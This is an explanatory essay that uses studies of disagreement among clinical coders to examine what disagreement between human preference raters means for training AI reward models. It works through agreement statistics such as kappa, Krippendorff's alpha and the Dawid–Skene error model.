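# How precisely trained people share concepts: evidence from clinical coding, and what it implies for human feedback to AI

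## Clinical coders, reward models, and what disagreement could mean

Clinical coders translate medical records into codes from a standard list. When a patient leaves hospital, a coder reads what the doctors wrote and picks a code for each condition and procedure. Hospitals use these codes for billing, and governments and researchers use them to count diseases. Coders are trained and follow written rules, but two coders who read the same record often choose different codes.

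Companies that build AI systems rely on similar work. They pay raters to read two answers from a language model and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those marks to score answers, and its scores guide the first model's training. Raters disagree too. More care will fix disagreement caused by carelessness, but not disagreement between raters who mean different things by "better". Researchers have measured disagreement among clinical coders for decades, so coding is a good place to find out how far training and rules can bring people to share a concept.

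### From a discharge note to a list of codes

Most hospital coding uses the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains. Its chapters group conditions by body system or type, and each chapter contains categories with three-character labels. The terminal codes are below the categories, at the most specific level, which is the level coders have to report. The US version, ICD-10-CM, has had 74,879 codes since its October 2026 update, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*.

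Here is an invented discharge note: "Woman, 71. Admitted with fever and cough. Chest X-ray shows pneumonia, cultures negative. Improved on antibiotics. Also has type 2 diabetes and stage 3 chronic kidney disease."

The coder first decides what to code. They leave out fever and cough because the rules require coding a disease instead of its usual symptoms. Three conditions remain, and the coder lists pneumonia first because it was the reason for the admission. *Using the ICD-10-CM*, a guide from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, gives two steps for finding the code: look up the term in the Alphabetic Index, then verify the code in the Tabular List. "Pneumonia" in the index leads to J18.9. In the Tabular List, J18.9 is in the chapter on respiratory diseases, under category J18, pneumonia with an unspecified organism. If the laboratory had grown *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, the right code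 would have been J13, which is a different category.

The diabetes takes more care to code. The index has an entry for type 2 diabetes without complications (E11.9) and another for type 2 diabetes with chronic kidney disease (E11.22). Under US rules, the coder presumes that the two conditions are linked unless the doctor wrote otherwise, so the coder reports E11.22 and adds N18.30 for the stage of the kidney disease. A coder who forgot this rule would report E11.9 and N18.30 from the same note, despite having the same understanding of both diseases.

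ICD exists for statistics and billing, and it leaves out much that a doctor would want to know. SNOMED CT is a vocabulary for the clinical record itself. It has more than 360,000 concepts, which cover procedures, drugs and anatomy as well as diseases, and it is used in more than eighty countries, according to SNOMED International's *What is SNOMED CT?* Each concept has a number, one or more names, and relationships to other concepts in a logical form that a computer can process. *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* (Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues, 2018) points out that few concepts have a definition in prose.

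SNOMED CT often has more than one way to write the same thing. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Expressions* gives the example of "laparoscopic emergency appendectomy", the keyhole removal of an appendix in an emergency. A coder can use a single ready-made code, 174041007, which is the pre-coordinated form, or attach "priority = emergency" to the code for a laparoscopic appendectomy, which is the post-coordinated form. The two forms mean the same thing, and software can work that out from the logical definitions, but a plain comparison of the two code lists would show a mismatch. "Intolerance to histamine" has no ready-made code, so the coder has to assemble one from "intolerance to substance" and "histamine". Without post-coordination, SNOMED CT would need a separate concept for every such combination. SNOMED International's *Practical Guide to Postcoordination* warns that post-coordination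 requires skilled staff and specialised tools.

A map links SNOMED CT concepts to ICD-10 codes. According to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026), the map is intended for epidemiological, statistical and administrative reporting, so that a doctor's detailed entry can also be counted in national statistics.

### How a reward model learns from preference labels

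*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow requests, then collects human preferences and trains a reward model on them, and finally optimises the language model against the reward model's scores.

To collect the preferences, the developer shows a rater one request and two answers. The rater often marks how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce this to a binary preference label, with one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert stresses that "chosen" only means better than the alternative, so both answers may be wrong.

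The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the probability of a judge preferring answer A is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If one writes each strength as *e* raised to the power of a score *s*, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

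which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Only the gap counts. Add ten points to every answer and no probability changes.

The reward model is typically a language model with an extra output that produces a single number. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. If A scores two points higher than B and the rater chose A, the loss is 0.13. If the rater chose B, the loss is 2.13, and the adjustment moves the two scores closer together.

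The formula therefore represents disagreement between raters as a gap between scores. If 70% of raters prefer A, the fitted gap is about 0.85 points, whether the other 30% misread the answers or have a different idea of what a good answer is, because each answer has one score and the formula has no term for the rater. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that the model is useful because it gives a simple loss, but that it does not capture every source of variation in preferences. Alternatives include generative reward models, which write a critique of an answer and then produce a score from the critique. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a large set of human preference data, also covers these models.

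### Why two people give one item different labels

When two people label the same item differently, there are four possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

Two people may disagree because one of them made a mistake. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues had two medically trained annotators assign SNOMED CT codes to fragments of clinical text. They attributed most mismatches to carelessness, such as typing and copy-and-paste errors, though they judged this from the annotations alone. A rater comparing two AI answers might click the left one while meaning the right one, or miss an arithmetic error while skimming. Label noise consists of labels like these, which the rater would withdraw after a second careful look.

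A second look does not help someone who lacks the information. The fragments in that study were only 400 to 600 characters long, and in one of them "MVT qd" was annotated as a daily multivitamin when it stood for three cancer drugs, taken daily. Anyone with the whole record would probably have avoided this mistake. Sometimes the whole record isn't enough either, and ICD has codes for that case. Unbound Medicine explains that "NOS" marks a condition for which the documentation is too thin to support a more specific code. With AI answers, what is missing is often the rater's knowledge of the subject. A rater who cannot check a claim about drug interactions has little to go on except tone, and Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that raters may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

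Two people can also have the same facts, understand them in the same way, and still follow different conventions, meaning consistent habits about what to label and how specifically. In the SNOMED CT study, one annotation of a urine drug screen used separate codes for the drug test and the urine specimen, although a single code covers both. Nobody had misunderstood what happened to the patient. The study's guideline was to use as few codes as possible, so this can be called a mistake, but where no rule exists, either habit is equally good. The NHS coding standards describe the same problem in ICD-10, where WHO gives specific instructions in some areas and only general guidance in others, which leads to differing interpretations and less comparable data. Raters can differ in the same way when two answers are correct and the instructions do not mention length. One rater habitually chooses the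 short answer and another the thorough one, and a single sentence about length in the instructions would resolve the disagreement.

Two annotators may also disagree because they have different concepts. The guideline for the SNOMED CT study includes the phrase "modest normocytic anaemia" and codes "modest" as "mild". An annotator who had read the whole record carefully could still take it to mean "moderate", because people draw the line between mild and moderate illness in different places. Similarly, suppose two raters must choose the more helpful reply to someone who wants to lose ten kilos in a month. One reply sets out a crash diet and the other explains why a crash diet is a bad idea. The raters could read both replies carefully and still disagree, because one thinks helping people means giving them what they ask for and the other thinks it means looking after their health. A rule can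 make them choose the same label, but one of them will then be applying a rule they think is wrong.

Concept ambiguity is the disagreement that remains when careful people have the same information, because the category or instruction can be read in more than one way. It includes differences in convention as well as in concept, and the line between the two is not sharp. Unlike slips, both persist, so the same person asked again should give the same label.

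### How far untrained people share everyday concepts

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) separated stable differences from noise by asking each question twice. They recruited 1,799 people in the US through an online marketplace for small tasks and gave each person one target, either an animal such as a finch or a politician such as Joe Biden. Each question had the same form, such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Nine other animals make 36 such pairs. Each person saw every pair twice and guessed each time how many people out of 100 would agree with their answer.

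People gave the same answer when asked again 88% of the time. To measure agreement between people, the researchers used a clustering model that grouped people together when their answers differed about as much as one person's answers did on repetition, and that tended to use fewer groups where the data allowed. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group, and so shared a concept, ran from about 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. Over most of the range of actual agreement, people expected about two thirds of others to agree with them.

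The paper also gives an average agreement between people of 50%, with values as low as 33% for some words. The 33% can't be a plain agreement rate, because if a share *p* of a large group picks one of two options, two random members agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than one half. The clustering result is therefore safer to rely on than these agreement figures. It also held up in a second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?". The second experiment gave 6 to 11 variants for animals, compared with 5 to 13 in the first. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but they were split over whether seals are graceful.

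How similar two things are depends on the basis of comparison, as Marti and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who judges penguins by habitat may know the same facts about them as someone who judges by ancestry. The experiment let participants choose the basis, and they had no common training and no rules. The result therefore mixes differing conventions with differing concepts, and it does not show that people disagree about which birds are finches.

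### Coding as a test case, and its limits

Clinical coders share detailed written rules. CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), the official US coding rules, run to 121 pages, with separate headings on when to code a symptom, how to handle an uncertain diagnosis and how much detail a code needs. The Tabular List adds further instructions. Because payments and public statistics depend on the codes, there has long been a reason to check them against the medical records. People who rate AI responses also get written instructions, some of them intricate according to Lambert, but the buyer and the data company agree on these for each purchase. If coders still disagree after all their training, raters who have to interpret a word like "helpful" probably disagree too.

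The comparison is weakest on the number of options, since a US coder picks from tens of thousands of codes and a rater picks between two answers. Two raters choosing at random would agree half the time, while two coders choosing at random would almost never agree, so raw agreement rates from the two fields can't be compared directly. This is one reason researchers use chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. The disagreements also differ in size. If one coder writes J18.9 and another J13, both have reported pneumonia, but two raters who disagree have ranked the answers in opposite orders.

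Coders also differ from raters because their task is to describe, not evaluate. A coder has to find the codes that the record supports, and a panel of experts can usually settle which codes those are. Bista writes that preference labels are judgments, not ground truth, and that reasonable raters may differ. There may be no correct answer for an expert to find. If anything, differing concepts should therefore explain more of the disagreement among raters than among coders.

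A coder who could defend either of two codes also has a reason to pick the one that pays more. Penn Foster's *Basic Medical Coding*, a beginners' course, presents the coder's job as making sure that physicians and hospitals receive accurate and complete payment. If everyone in a hospital picks the higher-paying code, they will agree with one another more often than their reading of the records would justify, and with an outside auditor less often. A rater's pay does not normally depend on which of two answers wins, so this part of the disagreement in coding has no close counterpart in human feedback.

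## How agreement is measured and converted into an error rate

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two people give the same label. For a larger group, researchers average this rate over every pair.

In one experiment, coding specialists who read the same hospital discharge letters gave the main diagnosis the same terminal code 46.8% of the time. Suppose two raters choosing between two AI answers pick the same one 73% of the time. They would agree half the time by choosing at random, so their higher figure doesn't necessarily mean they are more consistent than the specialists.

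### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that chance would produce. If p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is the agreement in excess of chance divided by the largest excess possible, as the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* explains. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

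Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each used every label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels at random. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) gives the example of two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who read the records of 149 Winnipeg patients. Each sorted the patients into four groups, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same group for 64 patients, or 43%. The Winnipeg neurologist chose "certain" for 56% of the patients and the New Orleans neurologist for 30%, so by chance they would both choose "certain" for 0.56 × 0.30, or about 17%. Adding the same product for the other three groups brings chance agreement to 28%, and kappa is (0.43 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.21.

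Kappa does not show the direction of the disagreement. The Winnipeg neurologist chose "certain" for 33 patients whom the New Orleans neurologist considered "probable", and the reverse happened only five times. Random slips would not be so lopsided, so the two neurologists probably drew the line between "probable" and "certain" in different places.

For the two raters, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46. The coding specialists' agreement rate was 26 percentage points lower, but their kappa was only 0.04 lower, at 0.42. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 8%. It is that high, despite the thousands of codes available, because the specialists all coded the same twelve letters, so only a few of the codes came up.

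Kappa has its own weakness, because it depends on how common each label is. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, compared two software filters that flag controversial questions. On 7,795 questions, the filters gave the same result 87% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.09. One filter flagged 1,052 questions and the other 87, and 64 questions were flagged by both. Nearly all of the agreement therefore came from questions that neither filter flagged, so the low kappa is fair in this case.

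In other cases kappa is too harsh. Suppose that 95% of records contain no sign of a disease, and that two coders each classify 90% of records correctly, with independent errors. They will agree on 82% of the records. Each will answer "absent" 86% of the time, so chance alone would produce 76% agreement, and kappa is only 0.25. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) reports a negative kappa for these figures, but it calculates chance agreement from the true share of 95% and not from the labels the coders would give.

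For this reason, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, advise against comparing kappas from different studies except in broad terms. The coding specialists and the two raters agree about equally well, and the remaining difference of 0.04 does not show that either group agrees better.

### Alpha, the intraclass correlation and overlap between lists

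Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives the example of Meg and Owen, who each label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six of them, so D_o is 0.4. Between them they used 0 fourteen times and 1 six times. Two labels drawn at random from those twenty differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442, which is D_e. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442 = 0.095, which means that Meg and Owen agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

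Cohen's kappa compares two people who have both labelled everything. Alpha works for any number of people and allows for missing labels. It also lets the researcher weight disagreements by size, so that a 1 and a 2 on a scale count as closer than a 1 and a 5. The weights affect the result quite a lot. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four people label twelve items from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.743 if the numbers are treated only as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as quantities with equal steps between them.

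Researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC) when people give scores, such as marks out of ten. In its simplest form,

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items)

The variance within items is the spread of different people's scores for the same item. If the variance between items is 3 and the variance within them is 1, the ICC is 0.75, so three quarters of the variation comes from differences between the items and one quarter from differences between the scorers.

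There are several versions of the ICC, and Geijer and colleagues warn that readers can't understand the figure without knowing which one the researcher chose. If one person always scores a point lower than another, an ICC for consistency will be perfect, but an ICC for agreement will not. An ICC can also describe either one person's scores or the average of several people's. The ICC for the average is higher, even though each person's scoring is no more reliable. If the ICC is 0.40 for one person, it is 5 × 0.40 / (1 + 4 × 0.40) = 0.77 for the average of five people.

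Clinical coders usually produce a list of codes, and two lists can match in part. Jaccard overlap measures this:

Jaccard = codes on both lists / codes on at least one list

For the woman with pneumonia, diabetes and kidney disease, one coder writes J18.9, E11.22 and N18.30. Another forgets the rule that links the two chronic conditions and writes J18.9, E11.9 and N18.30. The lists share two of four distinct codes, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.50. A stricter method counts only identical lists as a match and gives this pair a score of 0. *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders* (Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas, 2018) used the strict method when medical students assigned codes to items on medical forms. Shortening every code to its three-character category makes the two lists identical and raises the overlap to 1. The same two lists can therefore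 score 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the method. Jaccard overlap also does not correct for chance agreement.

### The customary thresholds

Landis and Koch named ranges of kappa: "poor" below zero, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80, and "almost perfect" above that. They wanted consistent names for discussing the agreement between the two neurologists and wrote that the divisions were "clearly arbitrary", but researchers have used them ever since.

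Krippendorff's thresholds for alpha are stricter than Landis and Koch's. According to the summary by Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024) in *K-Alpha Calculator*, 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 allows tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. One group of students in the study by Varghese and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.62, which is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale used in that study but poor by Krippendorff's standard. Alpha also depends on the type of label, and Krippendorff's own example with four people reaches 0.80 if the labels are ranks but not if they are unordered categories.

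A threshold can still be useful if a team sets it in advance and decides what to do if agreement falls below it. *Mapping the terminology of the early rescue chain* (Tegegne, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to link terms used by emergency services to ICD-11, the newest revision of the ICD. If alpha is below 0.67, the team will re-examine its rules and give the mappers more training. If alpha is zero or lower, the team will also redo all of the mapping. But reliability doesn't change abruptly at 0.67 or 0.80, and how much agreement is enough depends on what the labels are for.

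### Why agreement is not accuracy

People can agree on a wrong answer. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that if two people are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, they will agree on the wrong answer 4% of the time. Two people who always got such questions wrong would agree perfectly. In practice, the bigger problem is that hard items mislead people in the same way. In a project one of the two researchers had worked on, people marking names in a text tended to miss the same difficult names.

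Strict rules can also lead people to agree on classifications that nobody intended. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard to reach agreement and did, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Measuring accuracy requires a reference standard, but the person who sets it may also be inconsistent. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the person whose labels served as the reference relabeled 232 camera images after three months and changed 54% of the exact labels. The broader distinction between good and poor visibility was much more consistent, with 89% of the 161 images that received a visibility label both times staying in the same group.

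### From an agreement rate to a flip rate

Without a reference standard, one can still work out an error rate by making some assumptions. Suppose that every pair of AI answers has one correct preference label, and that each rater gives the wrong one with probability *e*, the flip rate. (This *e* has nothing to do with the constant in the Bradley–Terry formula.) Suppose also that the raters' errors are independent, and equally likely on every pair and in both directions. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

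agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Solving for the flip rate gives

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 73% corresponds to a flip rate of about 16%, and 63% corresponds to about 24.5%. At 73% agreement, both raters are wrong on about 2.6% of the pairs, and these errors are counted as agreement. Splitting the 27% disagreement equally between the two raters gives 13.5%, which is too low because it misses these shared errors.

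A small sample also makes the estimate imprecise. If two raters judge 100 pairs and agree on 73, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement rate runs from about 64% to 82%, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 10% to 23%. Passonneau and Carpenter complain that researchers rarely report such intervals for agreement statistics.

The formula's assumptions are a bigger worry. If some pairs are harder than others, the formula underestimates the average flip rate, because raters often make the same error on the hard pairs and those errors count as agreement. And if a pair has no correct label, it has no error rate to estimate.

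### Three datasets with the same agreement rate

Three invented datasets show how much an agreement rate can hide.

In dataset A, every pair has a better answer, and each rater prefers it with probability 0.84 whenever they see the pair. Two raters agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73.

In dataset B, 46% of the pairs are easy, and all the raters agree on them. In the other 54%, the answers are so close that each rater effectively picks at random. Two raters therefore agree on all of the easy pairs and, on average, half of the close ones, so their agreement rate is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73.

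In dataset C, the raters belong to two camps of equal size. The camps agree on 46% of the pairs and hold stable, opposite views on the other 54%. Perhaps one camp likes thorough answers and the other likes short ones. Two raters picked at random are in the same camp half the time, so they again agree with probability 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73.

All three datasets have a kappa of 0.46, so the formula gives each a flip rate of 16%. That figure is correct only for A. In B, people make no mistakes on the easy pairs and choose at random on the close ones, and in C they make no mistakes on any pair.

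More data can tell the datasets apart:

| Dataset | Two raters agree | Many raters judge the same pair | One rater judges the same pair twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | about 84 to 16 on every pair | 73% the same |
| B | 73% | unanimous on 46% of pairs, about 50 to 50 on 54% | 73% the same |
| C | 73% | unanimous on 46% of pairs, about 50 to 50 on 54% | 100% the same |

Having many raters judge each pair distinguishes A from B and C, but not B from C. One way to tell B from C is to ask the same rater about a close pair again. In B, the rater tosses a new coin and changes their answer half the time, while in C they give the same answer as before. Another way, if the raters have judged many of the same pairs, is to compare how often any two of them agree. In B, any two raters agree about 73% of the time, while in C, two raters from the same camp always agree and two from different camps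 agree only 46% of the time.

Dataset C is plausible. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) gives the example of liberal and conservative raters who judge the tone of political content by different standards, with each group applying its own standard consistently. Marti and colleagues relied on the same logic when they asked every question about finches and politicians twice.

Real raters are less steady than those in dataset C. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers, then judged some of the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and were less consistent when their original preference had been slight. If their views had been fixed, the figure would have been close to 100%. The sample is small, though, and the scale included "about the same", so some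 of the changes may have been from a slight preference to none.

Asking raters the same question again also has limits. Those who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Raters can also be consistently wrong. Someone who mistakenly believes that two drugs are safe together will make the same wrong choice every time. Repeating the question measures how much of the disagreement is unstable, but it doesn't show whether a stable answer reflects a considered view or a lasting misunderstanding.

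### Estimating each person's errors without knowing the truth

The flip-rate formula gives everyone the same error rate. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a model that estimates a separate set of error rates for each person, even when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene developed it for patient records, where several doctors may have recorded the same patient's history differently.

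In the model, each item has one hidden true category. Each category has a prevalence, the share of items that belong to it. Each person has a table of probabilities for how they label items from each true category. A cautious doctor, for instance, might report a condition in 70% of the patients who have it and almost never in anyone else.

Working out the error rates requires the true categories, which themselves have to be worked out from the error rates. The EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure", estimates each in turn. It can start with the majority vote as a rough guess at the true categories. It uses that guess to estimate each person's error rates, then uses the error rates to make a better guess, giving more weight to more reliable people. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

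Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which the model overrules the majority. Category 1 covers 20% of the items and category 2 covers 80%. Two people label an item 1 and a third person labels it 2. The first two often use label 1 wrongly: they give it to 40% and 30% of the items that really belong to category 2. They give it to 75% and 65% of the items that belong to category 1. The third person is better, and gives label 2 to 80% of category 2 items and only 10% of category 1 items. Multiplying the prevalence by the probability of each label gives

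category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The probability of category 1 is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three people chose it. The model can also use labels from people with a strong bias, as long as those labels vary with the true category. If someone uses the labels in the same proportions whatever the true category is, their labels have no effect on the result.

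The model needs enough people to label the same items. With two people and two categories, there are five unknowns (the prevalence, plus two error rates for each person), but the table of their answers contains only three independent numbers. At least three people are needed for there to be as many numbers as unknowns. The model can't be used on a dataset with one label per item. Most people also have to be right more often than wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter note that if too many people deliberately give wrong answers, the model can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

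The model also assumes that every item has a single true category and that, given that category, people's errors are independent. These two assumptions matter more for coders and raters than the earlier ones. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowdsourced labels for the meanings of words in sentences. It gave one label a high probability for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. But those probabilities depend on the assumption that each sentence has one right label. If the listed meanings overlap, the model will still select one and count the other choices as errors.

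The same thing happens with coding conventions. Suppose ten coders read the same 100 records and note whether to report anaemia. In 40 records a doctor treated the anaemia, and all ten coders report it. In 30 there is no anaemia, and none of them report it. In the other 30 a doctor mentioned a mild anaemia but did nothing about it, and no rule says whether to report it. Seven coders habitually report these cases and three don't. The model's best-fitting explanation is that 70 patients have a reportable anaemia, seven coders are perfect, and the other three miss 30 of the 70 cases, or 43%. With a different mix of coders, the model could have rated the same three people perfect. In dataset C, where the two camps are equal in size, the model has two equally good solutions, each treating one camp as always right and the other as wrong on 54% of the pairs.

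Comparing the three coders' labels can show that their errors have a common cause. If each coder missed 43% of the cases through independent slips, all three together would miss only about 8% of the cases, or five or six out of 70. Here all three miss the same 30, and none reports an anaemia that the others left out. Carelessness would not produce this pattern, so the sensible next step is to ask the coders what rule they are following.

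## Experiments in which several coders code the same record

In a German experiment on hospital coding with ICD-10, researchers compared pairs of people who had coded the same document and counted how often both gave the same main diagnosis. The 13 coding specialists had an agreement rate of 46.8%. The experiment also included 27 medical managers from hospitals, who coded 34 discharge letters, and 118 students, who coded 15 ready-made lists of diagnoses.

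| | Terminal codes: agreement | Terminal codes: kappa | Chapters: agreement | Chapters: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding specialists | 46.8% | 0.42 | 80.8% | 0.72 |
| Medical managers | 29.2% | 0.27 | 78.3% | 0.71 |

The managers agreed on terminal codes much less often than the specialists did, but about as often on chapters. Both groups could usually tell what kind of disease a letter was about. When two specialists chose different codes, the codes were still in the same chapter about 64% of the time. The specialists coded only 12 letters, so each letter accounts for about eight percentage points of their agreement rate, and two or three confusing letters could have lowered it a lot.

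Agreement was even lower on the complete list of diagnoses. The managers scored 0.21 on a measure designed for comparing lists, against 0.29 for the main diagnosis alone. The students had the best results of the three groups, probably because they didn't have to find the diagnoses in a letter first. But beginners often miss the exact code. When Stausberg and Lehmann (2005), in *Kodierübungen im Medizinstudium*, checked medical students' codes against a reference standard, 59.3% of the terminal codes were correct, compared with 91.5% at chapter level.

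Intensive care is harder to code because patients often have several failing organs at once. Misset, Nakache and colleagues (2008), in *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, drew 100 records at random from a French research database. The treating physician had already coded each record. Two senior physicians from other intensive care units then recoded each one from its two- to three-page summary, without seeing the original codes. Both had trained on the same national guidelines, which recommend 662 codes for intensive care.

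The researchers matched codes leniently, counting a diagnosis as a match wherever it appeared on the other physician's list and cutting longer codes to four characters. Still, both outside physicians listed the treating physician's main diagnosis in only 34% of cases. Just one did in 35%, and neither did in 31%. All three physicians agreed on 18% of the codes, and kappa was 0.26.

At least one of the three physicians coded shock in 31 of the 100 patients, but all three did so in only nine. A study that used these codes to select patients with shock could therefore include 31 patients or nine, depending on whether it required the code from one physician or from all three.

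Some of the disagreement probably arose because the treating physician had seen the patient, while the two outside physicians had only the summary. For acute respiratory failure, the most common diagnosis, kappa was 0.42 between the outside physicians but only about 0.25 between each of them and the treating physician. For left ventricular failure, it was 0.67 between the outside physicians, and 0.50 and 0.46 between each of them and the treating physician. With 100 records, these estimates are imprecise, and some of the gap could be due to chance.

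### SNOMED CT: three companies and six languages

For *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts*, Andrews, Richesson and Krischer (2007) sent the same 319 items to three companies that sell coding services. The items were questions and answers from the forms of 15 rare-disease studies. The companies had to choose SNOMED CT concepts for the core meaning of each question, and they could use pre-coordinated or post-coordinated codes. They also reported how certain they were and how precise they thought their codes were.

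Andrews and colleagues found no significant agreement between the companies, even with "a very liberal definition of agreement". In their paper on annotation errors, Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues report 33% agreement between the companies on the same concepts. They also cite an experiment in which three physicians coding with SNOMED CT fully agreed 44% or 53% of the time, depending on which browser they used to search for concepts.

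Companies could understand a question and still interpret the instruction to code its "core concept" differently. For example, given the hypothetical question "Has the patient had a seizure in the past month?", one company might code a seizure, another a history of seizures, and a third might add the time limit. Some of the mismatches may also have been between equivalent pre-coordinated and post-coordinated codes.

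ASSESS CT, a European project set up to advise the European Commission on whether to adopt SNOMED CT as a core terminology, tested whether the problem was specific to SNOMED CT. *Quantitative analysis of manual annotation of clinical text samples* (Miñarro-Giménez, Cornet and colleagues, 2019) reports the project's agreement figures. The team prepared 60 short clinical texts in English, Swedish, French, Dutch, German and Finnish. Two annotators per language, or three for French, coded the same 20 texts. Each annotator worked in a separate spreadsheet, first dividing the text into meaningful phrases and then coding each phrase.

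The annotators used SNOMED CT where their language had a version, along with a large collection of other terminologies. The German annotators also used a set of terminologies common in Germany, including ICD-10. The team calculated two versions of Krippendorff's alpha, giving partial credit when two sets of codes overlapped. The loose version compared only the codes, while the strict version also compared the annotators' judgments of how well the codes covered the phrase.

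| Language and terminology | Strict alpha | Loose alpha |
|---|---|---|
| English, SNOMED CT | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| English, other terminologies | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Swedish, SNOMED CT | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Swedish, other terminologies | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| French, SNOMED CT | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| German, local terminologies | 0.46 | 0.70 |

The French figures are the lowest in the project and the Swedish figures are the highest. Three annotators coded the French text, instead of two, and the French translation of SNOMED CT was incomplete. No strict alpha came near Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.67, and no loose alpha reached 0.80.

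In English, agreement was practically the same with the other terminologies as with SNOMED CT, even though they had about seven times as many concepts. The annotators also used almost the same number of different codes in both cases, 1,056 compared with 1,069, so most of the extra concepts apparently never came into consideration for these texts. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues point out that their method may underestimate agreement, because it treats two closely related codes as a complete mismatch.

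### Shorter texts and smaller code lists

Coders also disagree in general practice, where they can deal with one problem at a time. In a German study of 8,877 patients from 209 practices, two people coded each case with ICD-10. Agreement on chapters was satisfactory, with an average kappa of 0.675 for new problems and 0.685 for chronic ones. The averages fell to 0.384 and 0.428 for three-character categories, and to 0.166 and 0.199 for terminal codes. Both terminal-code averages are lower than the 0.27 for medical managers in the hospital experiment.

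Coders can agree more when the list of codes is much shorter. In *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners’ free-text diagnoses*, two people coded diagnoses from general practice with 105 codes, many of which were whole ICD categories or groups of categories. Kappa was at least 0.81 for 69 of the codes and between 0.61 and 0.81 for another 28. For high blood pressure without organ damage it was 0.97. The two coders didn't have to choose between the finer varieties of a disease, which is where coders in the German study disagreed most.

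In *RuCCoD* (Nesterov, Sakhovskiy and colleagues, 2025), three medical experts coded the diagnoses that doctors had written at the end of 500 Russian patient records. The researchers wanted to test software for automatic coding, and accepted a code if at least two of the experts had chosen it. Agreement, measured as the number of accepted codes divided by the number of different codes that anyone had chosen, was 50%.

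This measure is fairly generous. Suppose three experts' lists are A, B, C; A, B, D; and A, E. Two of the five different codes, A and B, appear on at least two lists, so agreement is 40%, but the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of lists is only 33%. So the 50% figure doesn't mean that any two experts shared half their codes.

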